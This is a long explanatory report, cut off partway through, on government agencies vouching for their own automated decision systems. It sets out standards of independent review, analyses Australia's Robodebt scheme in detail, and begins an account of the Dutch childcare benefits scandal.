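# When government agencies certify their own algorithms: failures and lessons for overseeing advanced AI

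## What it means for an agency to certify its own system

Government agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, how large it should be, whether a claimant owes money back and whom to investigate for fraud. This is usually called automated decision-making (ADM), which means using software to make an administrative decision or to take a step that largely settles one. Some systems calculate a payment from a formula in an act of parliament. Others recommend a decision to an official, or gather and match the data the official will rely on.

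Such systems have harmed large numbers of people in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. While the harm continued, the agencies running these systems assured ministers, courts, watchdogs and the public that the systems were lawful and accurate.

Self-certification means that the agency that deploys a system also issues the assurance that it is lawful, accurate or safe, and others rely on that assurance. The deploying agency is the public body that uses the system to make or prepare decisions, whoever built it. An assurance is a claim that a system meets a stated standard, together with the evidence for it. An agency that tests its own software before launch is certifying itself only if someone else, such as a minister, judge or auditor, accepts the results without checking further.

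The word "certification" has a stricter meaning in product safety. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, reserves it for a statement by a third party independent of both the maker and the user. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a "supplier's declaration of conformity". By these definitions, an agency can only make a declaration about its own system, not certify it, and problems arise when others treat the declaration as a certificate.

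### What the agency vouches for

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends testing to ensure that decisions are "legal, accurate, fair and consistent". Agencies often also claim that a person checks the results. Each of these five claims needs its own evidence.

A system is lawful if a statute authorises both the decision and its automation, and if the software leaves room for any discretion the statute gives to officials. Testing the code cannot establish whether a system meets these conditions. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to link every business rule (a plain-language instruction that programmers turn into code) to the section of the act it comes from. A rule copied from a policy manual may repeat the manual's mistakes about the law.

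Accuracy is always judged against a standard. Engineers separate verification, which checks whether software meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. A program can follow a mistaken specification perfectly. Code also sometimes departs from a correct specification, which is why the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that publishing the business rules does not show that the code applies them correctly.

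Judging whether a system is fair to different groups requires comparing their error rates, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. The claim that people check the results depends on human override, meaning that officials can replace a system's result both legally and in practice. Evidence for that claim would include how long officials spend on each case, what they see on the screen and how often they disagree with the software.

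An invented example shows that one of these claims can be true when the others are not. An agency uses software to rule on 10,000 applications for a disability parking permit. It receives 9,000 online and 1,000 on paper, mostly from older people. The software gets 98 per cent of the online cases and 80 per cent of the paper ones right, so 9,620 of its 10,000 results are correct. The agency's target was 95 per cent, and it truthfully reports that the system passed. Yet paper applicants are ten times as likely to suffer an error. The statute also requires officials to consider hardship before they refuse anyone, and the software has no field for hardship, so even refusals that match the specification may be unlawful. An official clicks "confirm" on each refusal, but sees only the result and has half a minute to review it. A minister who hears only the accuracy claim, which is true, will probably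 assume that the other three are true as well.

### Five points of independence

Independent review is examination by someone who does not answer to the agency deploying the system. Reviewers meet this definition to different degrees, and we can compare them on five points: separation, access, competence, power and publication. These points come mostly from two existing standards, one from software engineering and one from public auditing.

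The engineering standard, IEEE 1012, divided independence into three parts in an annex to its 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means that reviewers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem, using their own test tools where possible. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the review budget, so they cannot divert the money when a project runs late.

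The annex grades five arrangements by how much of each part they preserve. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation has all three parts. In the "internal" form, the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not write the software, which weakens all three. According to the annex, regulations generally require the classical form where failure could cause deaths or significant social or financial loss. A benefits system that could wrongly bill thousands of people would seem to meet that description, although compliance with the standard is voluntary.

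IEEE has revised the standard several times, most recently in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), and the three-part division is still used in government. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* applies it to human spaceflight and to projects costing more than $1 billion. NASA's own facility does the reviews, under a separate chain of command and with a separate budget. A reviewer can therefore belong to the same agency as the developers and still have a good deal of separation from them.

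Public auditors approached independence as a constitutional question. INTOSAI, the world association of national audit institutions, first endorsed its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) in 2007. The declaration has eight principles on appointment, access, reporting and resources. The table compares both standards with the five points.

| Point | Question | IEEE 1012 (2004 edition) | Mexico Declaration |
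|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewer? | Separate organisation and separate budget | Long fixed terms; appointment, removal and budget outside the executive's control |
| Access | What can the reviewer compel the agency to hand over? | Reviewers choose what to examine | Direct, unrestricted access to all necessary documents |
| Competence | Does the reviewer understand the system and the law? | Own staff and own analysis of the problem | Sufficient staff and money; recognised audit standards |
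| Power | Can the reviewer stop the system, or only recommend? | Findings go to programme management | Follow-up on recommendations; sanctions only where the mandate includes them |
| Publication | Who reads the findings, and when? | Developers and management, at the same time | Auditors decide content and timing, and may publish |

Neither standard requires that a reviewer be able to halt a system. Power therefore needs separate attention, because an agency may ignore the report of a reviewer that meets every other condition. INTOSAI also concedes that no audit institution currently meets all the declaration's provisions, and that no state body can be absolutely independent of the state. Since independence is a matter of degree, it helps to know which conditions a reviewer does not fully meet.

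A US federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw in the version current in January 2025, lets the responsible federal department require an independent review of a state's system project. The reviewer must normally be independent of the state and must send its results to the federal agencies at the same time as to the state, so the state cannot soften them first. The conditions that trigger a review are arguably too narrow, because they cover missed deadlines, cost overruns, poor procurement and similar trouble with the project but do not explicitly include wrong decisions about claimants.

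### Who can do the checking

*Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) sorts the controls on automated government decisions into three kinds: managerial controls inside the executive, political controls such as ombudsmen, auditors and parliamentary committees, and legal controls, which work mainly through the courts. The people nearest the system tend to see it early but have little freedom, and outsiders, who have more, usually arrive late.

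In-house lawyers can examine a system's legal basis before launch, when the system is still easy to change. But they answer to the agency's head, and their advice normally stays confidential, so an agency can shelve it or avoid asking awkward questions in the first place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's checklist recommends external legal advice on the risks of automation, but the checklist is not mandatory.

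Internal auditors have the best access of anyone and can follow a case through the agency's own records, but their closeness to the teams they review is a weakness. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on how US agencies should govern their use of AI, urges agencies to build their own capacity for evaluation but cautions that internal auditors may share those teams' blind spots. It would have inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, judge whether internal audit is adequate.

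A hired consultant may bring skills that the agency lacks, but the agency picks the firm, writes the terms of reference, pays the bill and often decides who reads the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI companies, includes remedies that would also suit public bodies: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop clients from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and client. A consultant's skill is not guaranteed either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a market in which the quality of services is unclear, firms struggle to find qualified staff and clients withhold information that reviewers need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators of commercial AI models also have trouble getting the access they need, because developers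 decide who sees a model and in what form.

An ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints about agencies, sees patterns in those complaints that the agency's own tests may miss. Ombudsmen can usually demand documents and publish reports, but in most jurisdictions they can only recommend changes, not order them. They also tend to be generalists, so they may have to take an agency's technical explanations on trust.

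An audit institution examines whole programmes and reports to the legislature. It typically has strong rights of access to information, and its head has secure tenure. It examines how the government carries out a policy, but under the INTOSAI principles auditors do not normally judge the policy itself. They can find that a debt-recovery system costs more than it collects, but would not usually say that the government should stop pursuing such debts. They also do much of their work after the government has acted.

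Data protection authorities supervise the use of personal information. In the European Union, they can order an agency to stop processing data in a particular way, a power few other watchdogs have. However, they can rule only on how data is used. An authority can find that an agency had no right to match two databases, but someone else decides whether a claimant was entitled to a benefit.

Tribunals and courts can make binding rulings. A tribunal that reviews the merits of a decision can correct one person's result, and a higher court can declare the whole method unlawful. Both must wait until someone brings a case, and people on low incomes seldom have the money or evidence to do so. An agency can also settle the cases it expects to lose to avoid a ruling on the method. Courts are a better check on lawfulness than on fairness between groups. Ng finds that challenges to irrational or procedurally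 unfair results have succeeded in Australia, Britain and the United States. Discrimination claims over biased data or code have mostly failed, because the legal tests are hard to satisfy for software.

A legislature has the widest powers of all. It can summon ministers, cut off funds and rewrite the statute. But it has few technical staff and relies heavily on what agencies and auditors tell it, so a false assurance to it can do great damage.

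### The case for self-assessment, and its limits

An agency still needs to test its own system. Its staff know the data, the older systems underneath and the unusual cases that no outsider would think to try. IEEE sees access to such people as the benefit of internal review, and accepts that it sometimes outweighs the loss of objectivity. External review is also slow and expensive. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme under which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. If an agency waited that long over every change to a payment formula, it could not keep up with changes in the law.

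Responsibility is another reason for an agency to certify its own system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says any law that allows automated decisions should name an office-holder, such as the head of the department, who is ultimately responsible for them. If an outside body certified the system, the office-holder could blame that body when something went wrong, which could weaken this responsibility.

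According to Carnahan and Phelps, a maker's own declaration is enough when the consequences of failure are low, or when there are suitable penalties or ways to remove a faulty product. An online form for booking a library room easily meets this test. A system that raises debts against welfare recipients does badly on it because the harm can be severe, the recipients cannot switch to another agency, and the agency that vouched for the system usually decides whether to withdraw it.

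An agency also has incentives to approve its own system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists self-interest and self-review among the threats to an auditor's judgement. Self-review arises when auditors must evaluate work that they themselves supplied. An agency that assesses its own system faces both threats. It may already have promised the savings to the treasury, and an adverse finding could lead to refunds, embarrass a minister and end the project. The US National Academies observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut back independent checking of software, even though large changes under a deadline are a reason to do more of it.

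An agency's certification of its own system can mislead even if nobody lies. Reviewers who share the developers' assumptions will miss the errors that those assumptions hide, and managers can choose to report the one measure on which the system does well.

A minister can learn much less from an agency's approval of its own system than from an independent reviewer's. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one system in five has a serious flaw. An independent reviewer approves 95 per cent of the sound systems and 20 per cent of the flawed ones, so 5 per cent of the systems it approves are flawed. An agency with a stake in the answer approves every sound system and 90 per cent of the flawed ones, whether from blind spots or from wishful thinking. The minister learns almost nothing from the agency's approval, because about 18 per cent of the systems it approves are flawed, compared with 20 per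 cent of all systems.

An agency's rejection of its own system is stronger evidence than its approval. In this example, the agency never rejects a sound system, so a rejection proves that the system is unsound. Real agencies also have little reason to invent faults in their own work, so a failed test or an internal legal opinion that doubts a scheme is more informative to an outside reviewer than any number of favourable reports. Agencies have every reason to withhold such documents, and a reviewer without the power to compel their release will probably never see them.

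## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. It compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. Before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services doubted that the method was lawful, but the government took five years to accept that they were right.

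Much of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the overview from the inquiry's report. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers the rest chapter by chapter.

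### How averaging created debts

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole financial year. Human Services estimated fortnightly earnings from these figures by income averaging, which means dividing the total for a longer period evenly among its fortnights, as if pay had been constant. Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut.

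The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the system calculated debts. It took a person's annual earnings from the tax data and divided them equally among the fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, Human Services inferred that the person had under-reported and asked them to prove otherwise. If they did not, the department recalculated their benefit using the average and demanded that they repay the difference.

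In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, loses the job, and receives benefit for the other 13 while earning nothing. The benefit rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of earnings each fortnight does not affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents.

| Amount per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
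|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$0 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$500 |

The benefit falls to nothing at an income of A$1,000, so the system calculates that the person should have received no benefit all year. The person reported honestly every fortnight and owes nothing, but the system records a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, to which Human Services could add a 10 per cent penalty of A$650.

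There would be no debt if the employer had given the tax office the exact dates of the job. The system often averaged income over the period the employer had stated, which here would put A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest. But employers only had to state the financial year, so whether an honest person received a debt notice could depend on how a former employer had filled in a form.

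Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never varies, but it is a poor guide to anyone else's income. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

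Human Services had evidence of the problem from the start. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the agency's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. That figure does not measure the size of the differences, and some errors favoured the recipient. Even so, an agency needs a strong justification before it bills people using a method whose results nearly always differ from careful manual calculation.

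### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

The department was already matching welfare records against tax data before Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the report of an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the older process. The match produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that carried the highest risk. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, require the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate and had to find evidence before it could raise a debt.

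Under Robodebt, Human Services raised a debt based on the discrepancy alone unless the recipient could disprove it. The department still had the legal power to demand records from employers but stopped using it for these reviews. Glenn lists this change first among the scheme's main efficiencies. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly forty times the earlier number. It could do this many only because recipients now did most of the work.

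Many people had no realistic way to prove their past earnings. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Human Services wrote to former recipients at the addresses it had on file. If they had moved and never saw the letter, it averaged their income and raised the debt anyway. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

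People could also incur a debt by answering truthfully. The first letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned over the stated period. The person in the example would recognise A$26,000 as correct and confirm it. The system would then average that sum over the whole year without prior warning. By 27 January 2017, according to the Royal Commission's overview in barnoldlaw, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

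The Royal Commission called the removal of staff from the process a key factor in the harm. Automation allowed the department to send 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. Bringing staff back did not fix the problem, because they had to apply the same mistaken rule as the software. In 2017 the responsible minister had the department add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging, but Human Services still used averaging in somewhere between 52 and 66 per cent of debt calculations over the next three financial years.

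### Legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to find savings. In a June 2014 minute, the branch said the law was no obstacle, citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging in specific circumstances. The officials behind the proposal were not lawyers and had misread the section as permitting averaging in general.

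Social Services, which knew the legislation better, asked its in-house lawyers for an opinion late that year. The lawyers advised that a debt worked out from averaged annual income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department's policy staff added that the amount might also be wrong. In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. It did not pass on the legal opinion, although the government's rules on legal services required it to take reasonable steps to do so. Human Services had no legal advice of its own about the scheme's use of averaging until January 2017, after it had been raising debts this way for a year and a half.

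New legislation would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in parliament. Human Services put the plan to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, in a minute of 12 February 2015 that mentioned the need for legislative change. He signed it eight days later, agreeing that the two departments should develop both the proposal and the legislation.

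By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said the plan required no legislation. It did not mention averaging, and the version that went to Cabinet's expenditure committee on 25 March stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it. The proposal still envisaged 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded from this that nobody closely involved could have believed the department had dropped averaging.

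Most ministers on the committee had no reason to suspect a legal problem. The paperwork included a checklist with the question "Is legislation required?", and readers took a "no" to mean that lawyers had examined the point and found no difficulty. But the only legal opinion on the proposal indicated that legislation was required. The Royal Commission found that Marise Payne, the human services minister, was entitled to rely on the assurance. But it concluded that Morrison, who had read in February that the plan needed legislation, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why that had changed.

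Human Services had another chance to reconsider after a pilot in mid-2015. About 60 per cent of recipients in the pilot did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed, so most people in the full scheme were likely to receive a debt based on averaging alone. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether the secretary was told the results in person or never received them.

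### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

By December 2016 newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, then led by acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn, opened an investigation in January 2017. It covered whether the scheme complied with the law, so it could reveal that the scheme had no legal basis.

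On 6 January, an acting secretary at Human Services had asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the permanent secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told officials to stop preparing the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the same events and concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

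Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention their department's 2014 legal opinion. They then asked a lawyer who had helped write it for a new opinion. She advised that the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient supplied nothing better. She cited no statute or case, and the Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her advice.

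On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Staff prepared a reply with both opinions attached, but according to the Royal Commission a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, decided to withhold the 2014 one. Human Services separately gave the Ombudsman the minute of February 2015, which mentioned the need for legislation, so the office asked again. On 1 March Social Services handed over both opinions. To reconcile them, it wrote that Human Services had changed the process after 2014 to let recipients correct the tax data, and that this had settled the legal concern. In fact, the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

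The Ombudsman's office therefore had the crucial opinion about a month before it reported, along with a contradictory opinion and a weak explanation. Its staff were unconvinced, and a draft of the report raised the question of legality, but the final version, published in April, left it out. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he chose not to comment on the question because he could not reach a clear view. He also accepted in evidence that he should have referred the department to a tribunal (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023).

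In the published report, Glenn instead wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. For the person in the example, the department had only an annual total of A$26,000 and no payslips, so a false debt of A$6,500 would count as accurate by this standard. Glenn had checked the calculation against the department's rules, which engineers call verification, but had not tested whether those rules produced the debts the law allowed. He still wrote that the rules accurately reflected the legislation.

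Glenn also rejected the claim that the scheme had a 20 per cent error rate. About one in five people the department contacted turned out to have no debt, much the same share as under the older process. He was right that this was not an error rate, but the comparison with the older process could not show that the other four in five owed money, because they included people who had never responded and whose debts came entirely from averaging.

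His report did some practical good. Human Services agreed to all eight of its recommendations, including clearer letters, more help in finding evidence of income and a review of some of the 10 per cent penalties. But clearer letters only made it easier to take part in a process that wrongly required people to disprove their debts.

The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the investigation "did more harm than good". The commission found at least seven reasons for Glenn to doubt the scheme's legality. It said he should have seriously considered getting an opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, or at least have formally recommended that Human Services seek outside advice. Glenn argued that he had no firm basis for calling the scheme unlawful. An ombudsman is not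 a court, but he could have recommended an outside opinion without ruling on the scheme's legality himself.

The Ombudsman's office was also reluctant to use its legal power to compel answers, even when the documents it received were obviously incomplete. Human Services officials came to treat the report's contents as negotiable, and the Royal Commission found no sign that anyone at the Ombudsman's office had corrected them. Afterwards ministers and officials cited the independent watchdog's report to journalists, welfare groups and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful, although that assurance had come largely from the two departments.

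Much the same thing happened in 2019. That February, a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent Human Services a draft follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, by then the department's secretary, replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and argued that the section might influence a pending court case. Manthorpe removed the section. On 27 March, before the report came out, Leon received a draft opinion from government lawyers that contradicted her assurance, but she did not tell Manthorpe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported that the department had made "significant progress".

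### Consultants, tribunals and lawyers

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in February 2017 to work on the scheme's operational problems. By June, PwC had almost finished a critical report. The department paid the rest of the fee but never received the report. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided against receiving it because its account of the scheme's deficiencies would be damaging. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded any record of an instruction to stop work, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction.

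Recipients could also challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, tribunal member and law professor Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told Human Services to recalculate using fortnightly salary records, which it had statutory powers to obtain. The Ombudsman seems not to have known about this ruling or others like it, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

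Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in the individual cases it lost, but it did not appeal and kept averaging other recipients' income. The department said it was free to disagree because not every tribunal member had taken the same view, but an appeal to a higher level would have settled the disagreement. An appeal would also have attracted publicity. Before Social Services dropped an appeal against another loss in 2018, an internal memo noted that pursuing it would make the question of illegality public. Human Services did not tell other tribunal members about the adverse rulings either, so each recipient had to win the same argument again.

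In 2018 Carney published an article criticising averaging, and another tribunal member relied on it in ruling the practice unlawful. The article and the ruling worried officials at Social Services, who obtained an opinion from a private law firm, Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the department to determine benefits by averaging tax data. Social Services paid the bill but never asked the firm to finalise its advice, and the Royal Commission found that the official responsible had not briefed the minister or the secretary on it. More than a year later, the government was still raising debts by the same method. On two occasions, outside reviewers had produced unwelcome findings and the department that hired them had left the work unfinished.

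The Royal Commission found that pressure within both departments had compromised the independence of their in-house lawyers. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes its description of their approach to giving advice as "remarkably passive". Although many lawyers were involved, the Royal Commission said, they had paid little attention to the legislation that governs benefits and debts. They also routinely left advice in draft, so that senior officials might never see it. At Human Services, the chief counsel knew in early 2017 that her staff could find only weak arguments for averaging, but she did not tell the department's leaders this in writing or urge them to get independent advice. The Royal Commission inferred that she knew they did not want to hear it.

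Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns major responsibility for the illegality to heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and to senior officials who did not insist on an independent opinion. This seems fair, because several lawyers identified the flaw, some more than once, but their superiors controlled what happened to the advice.

### The courts and the end of the scheme

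In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor advised the Department of Human Services, in draft, that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with irregular earnings and that no statute allowed the department to assume otherwise. The department could have defended averaging in court. It instead recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping the case would end, and so avoided a ruling.

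A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. Government lawyers had recommended seeking an opinion from very senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, but the department took five months to prepare and deliver its request. On 24 September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over precisely the period the employer had reported. Lawyers at Social Services had raised much the same objection in 2014.

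Even then, Human Services, newly renamed Services Australia, did not inform its minister until 29 October or Social Services until 7 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. The Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case on 27 November, according to an Ombudsman's report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2021). It declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the government had agreed to the orders, no judge ever heard the two sides argue over averaging. The scheme closed altogether in June 2020.

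Litigation worked where the earlier checks had failed because the department could not control it indefinitely. The department could pay for a report and leave it unfinished, or comply with one tribunal ruling and ignore its reasoning. It could also settle one court case, but it had no good answer to a second claimant with the same argument, or to the thousands who might follow. Even so, the Amato orders came late, four years after the first debts in 2015.

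### Costs and compensation

By then, recipients who owed nothing, or less than the government claimed, had paid large sums. The Canberra Times reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission puts refunds at A$746 million, an average of just under A$2,000 a person. The government also cancelled A$1.751 billion in unpaid debts.

The scheme cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Attorney-General's Department puts the estimated savings at A$406 million, under a tenth of the forecast, and the cost of building, running and dismantling the scheme at A$971 million. The net loss was about A$565 million.

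Recipients began a class action on the day the government stopped averaging. It settled in November 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a second claim.

These sums do not include the distress the scheme caused. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Services Australia could not supply a number, and the commission accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather.

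### The anti-corruption investigation

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog that had just begun work. They were Morrison, Campbell, Wilson, the Human Services chief counsel and two other senior officials. In April 2024 the watchdog decided to take no action, but an inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest concerning one of the six. A retired judge reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation, which a deputy commissioner ran without the commissioner's involvement.

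The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026, after private hearings with the six and 33 other witnesses. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the governing act defines it.

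The watchdog made its findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars key admissions made at its hearings from being used in criminal proceedings.

Both findings concern deception between public bodies. Withnell misled the department that knew the law, and Wilson misled the office that was meant to check on both departments. But deliberate deception by two people explains only part of what happened. Many others repeated the claim that averaging was long-standing and lawful, and some apparently believed it.

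### What the Royal Commission recommended

The inquiry made 57 recommendations, several of which address specific points where accurate information did not get through. It recommended that departments include in their Cabinet proposals any legal advice about the need for legislation, and that they finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions on social security, and that public servants have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman.

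In recommendation 17.1, one of two on automated decision-making in general, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain on their websites in plain language that they use automation and how it works, and that they make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who saw Robodebt's rules could have spotted the averaging step at once, without access to any recipient's file.

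Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technical side of a system and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not mention whether a system is lawful, which was the main thing the two departments got wrong, or a power to stop a system.

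## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

While Robodebt was running in Australia, the Dutch tax authority was ordering parents to repay childcare benefit and wrongly treating many of them as fraudsters. The Australian department had dropped cases to avoid a ruling on its method, but the Dutch agency defended its reading of the law in court. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted that reading from 2011 until 2019.

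The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 per cent for the lowest earners and about a third for the highest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the tax authority's use of algorithms. The authority's benefits division pays the money in advance and calculates the final amount later, so families often learned of a problem after they had spent the money on childcare.

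Three mechanisms harmed families in what people often call an algorithm scandal. A strict rule determined how much they had to repay. In group investigations, officials stopped payments to all the clients of a suspected childcare agency. A statistical risk model scored individual applications so that officials knew which to check first. Some families were harmed by more than one of these.

### The all-or-nothing rule

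Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost of their childcare, including the share the benefit did not cover. If they could prove only part of the payment, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Lawyers call this the "all-or-nothing" approach.

In a hypothetical case, two families each have a childcare bill of €10,000 for the year. One has a low income and receives benefits covering 90 per cent of the cost, while the other has a high income and receives benefits covering a third. Each family can prove that it paid €9,700, but missed a €300 instalment of its own contribution.

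| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €9,000 | €3,333 |
| Benefit due on proven costs of €9,700 | €8,730 | €3,233 |
| Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | €270 | €100 |
| Repayment under all or nothing | €9,000 | €3,333 |

The poorer family has to repay more than thirty times what a proportionate rule would require, and nearly three times as much as the richer family for the same mistake.

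A large debt could also lead to harsher treatment. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, and the parents had a debt of more than €3,000 or an annual benefit of more than €10,000, the tax authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Those parents could no longer repay in instalments. In the example, a debt of €9,000 would put the poorer family over the €3,000 threshold, but a debt of €270 would not.

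This rule is more clearly linked to the harm than the other two mechanisms are, because the rule itself turned small shortfalls into large debts. The court that had upheld it later concluded that full repayment was appropriate for parents who could not account for any of the money, but not for those who could prove part of their costs.

The government heard early on that the rule was too harsh. A parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, reported on the scandal in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). The report records that in August 2013 an official at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, called full repayment a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong.

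### Group investigations

The tax authority also ran investigations, known by the Dutch abbreviation CAF, into childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of organising fraud. In the best-known case, CAF 11, it stopped paying benefits to an agency's clients without first establishing that each had done something wrong.

Officials worked on an "80/20" assumption that about 80 per cent of a suspected agency's clients were fraudulent and 20 per cent honest. They accepted that their measures would also hit honest parents, who could not escape them. The National Ombudsman later examined the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case. Even if the assumption had been correct, about 46 of those families would have been honest.

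The evidence of harm in CAF 11 is strong. The Ombudsman found that the tax authority had left parents in serious financial trouble and long uncertainty. In November 2019, a government advisory committee concluded that the authority's method had been institutionally biased. Two more reports in March 2020 showed that the problems went well beyond this case.

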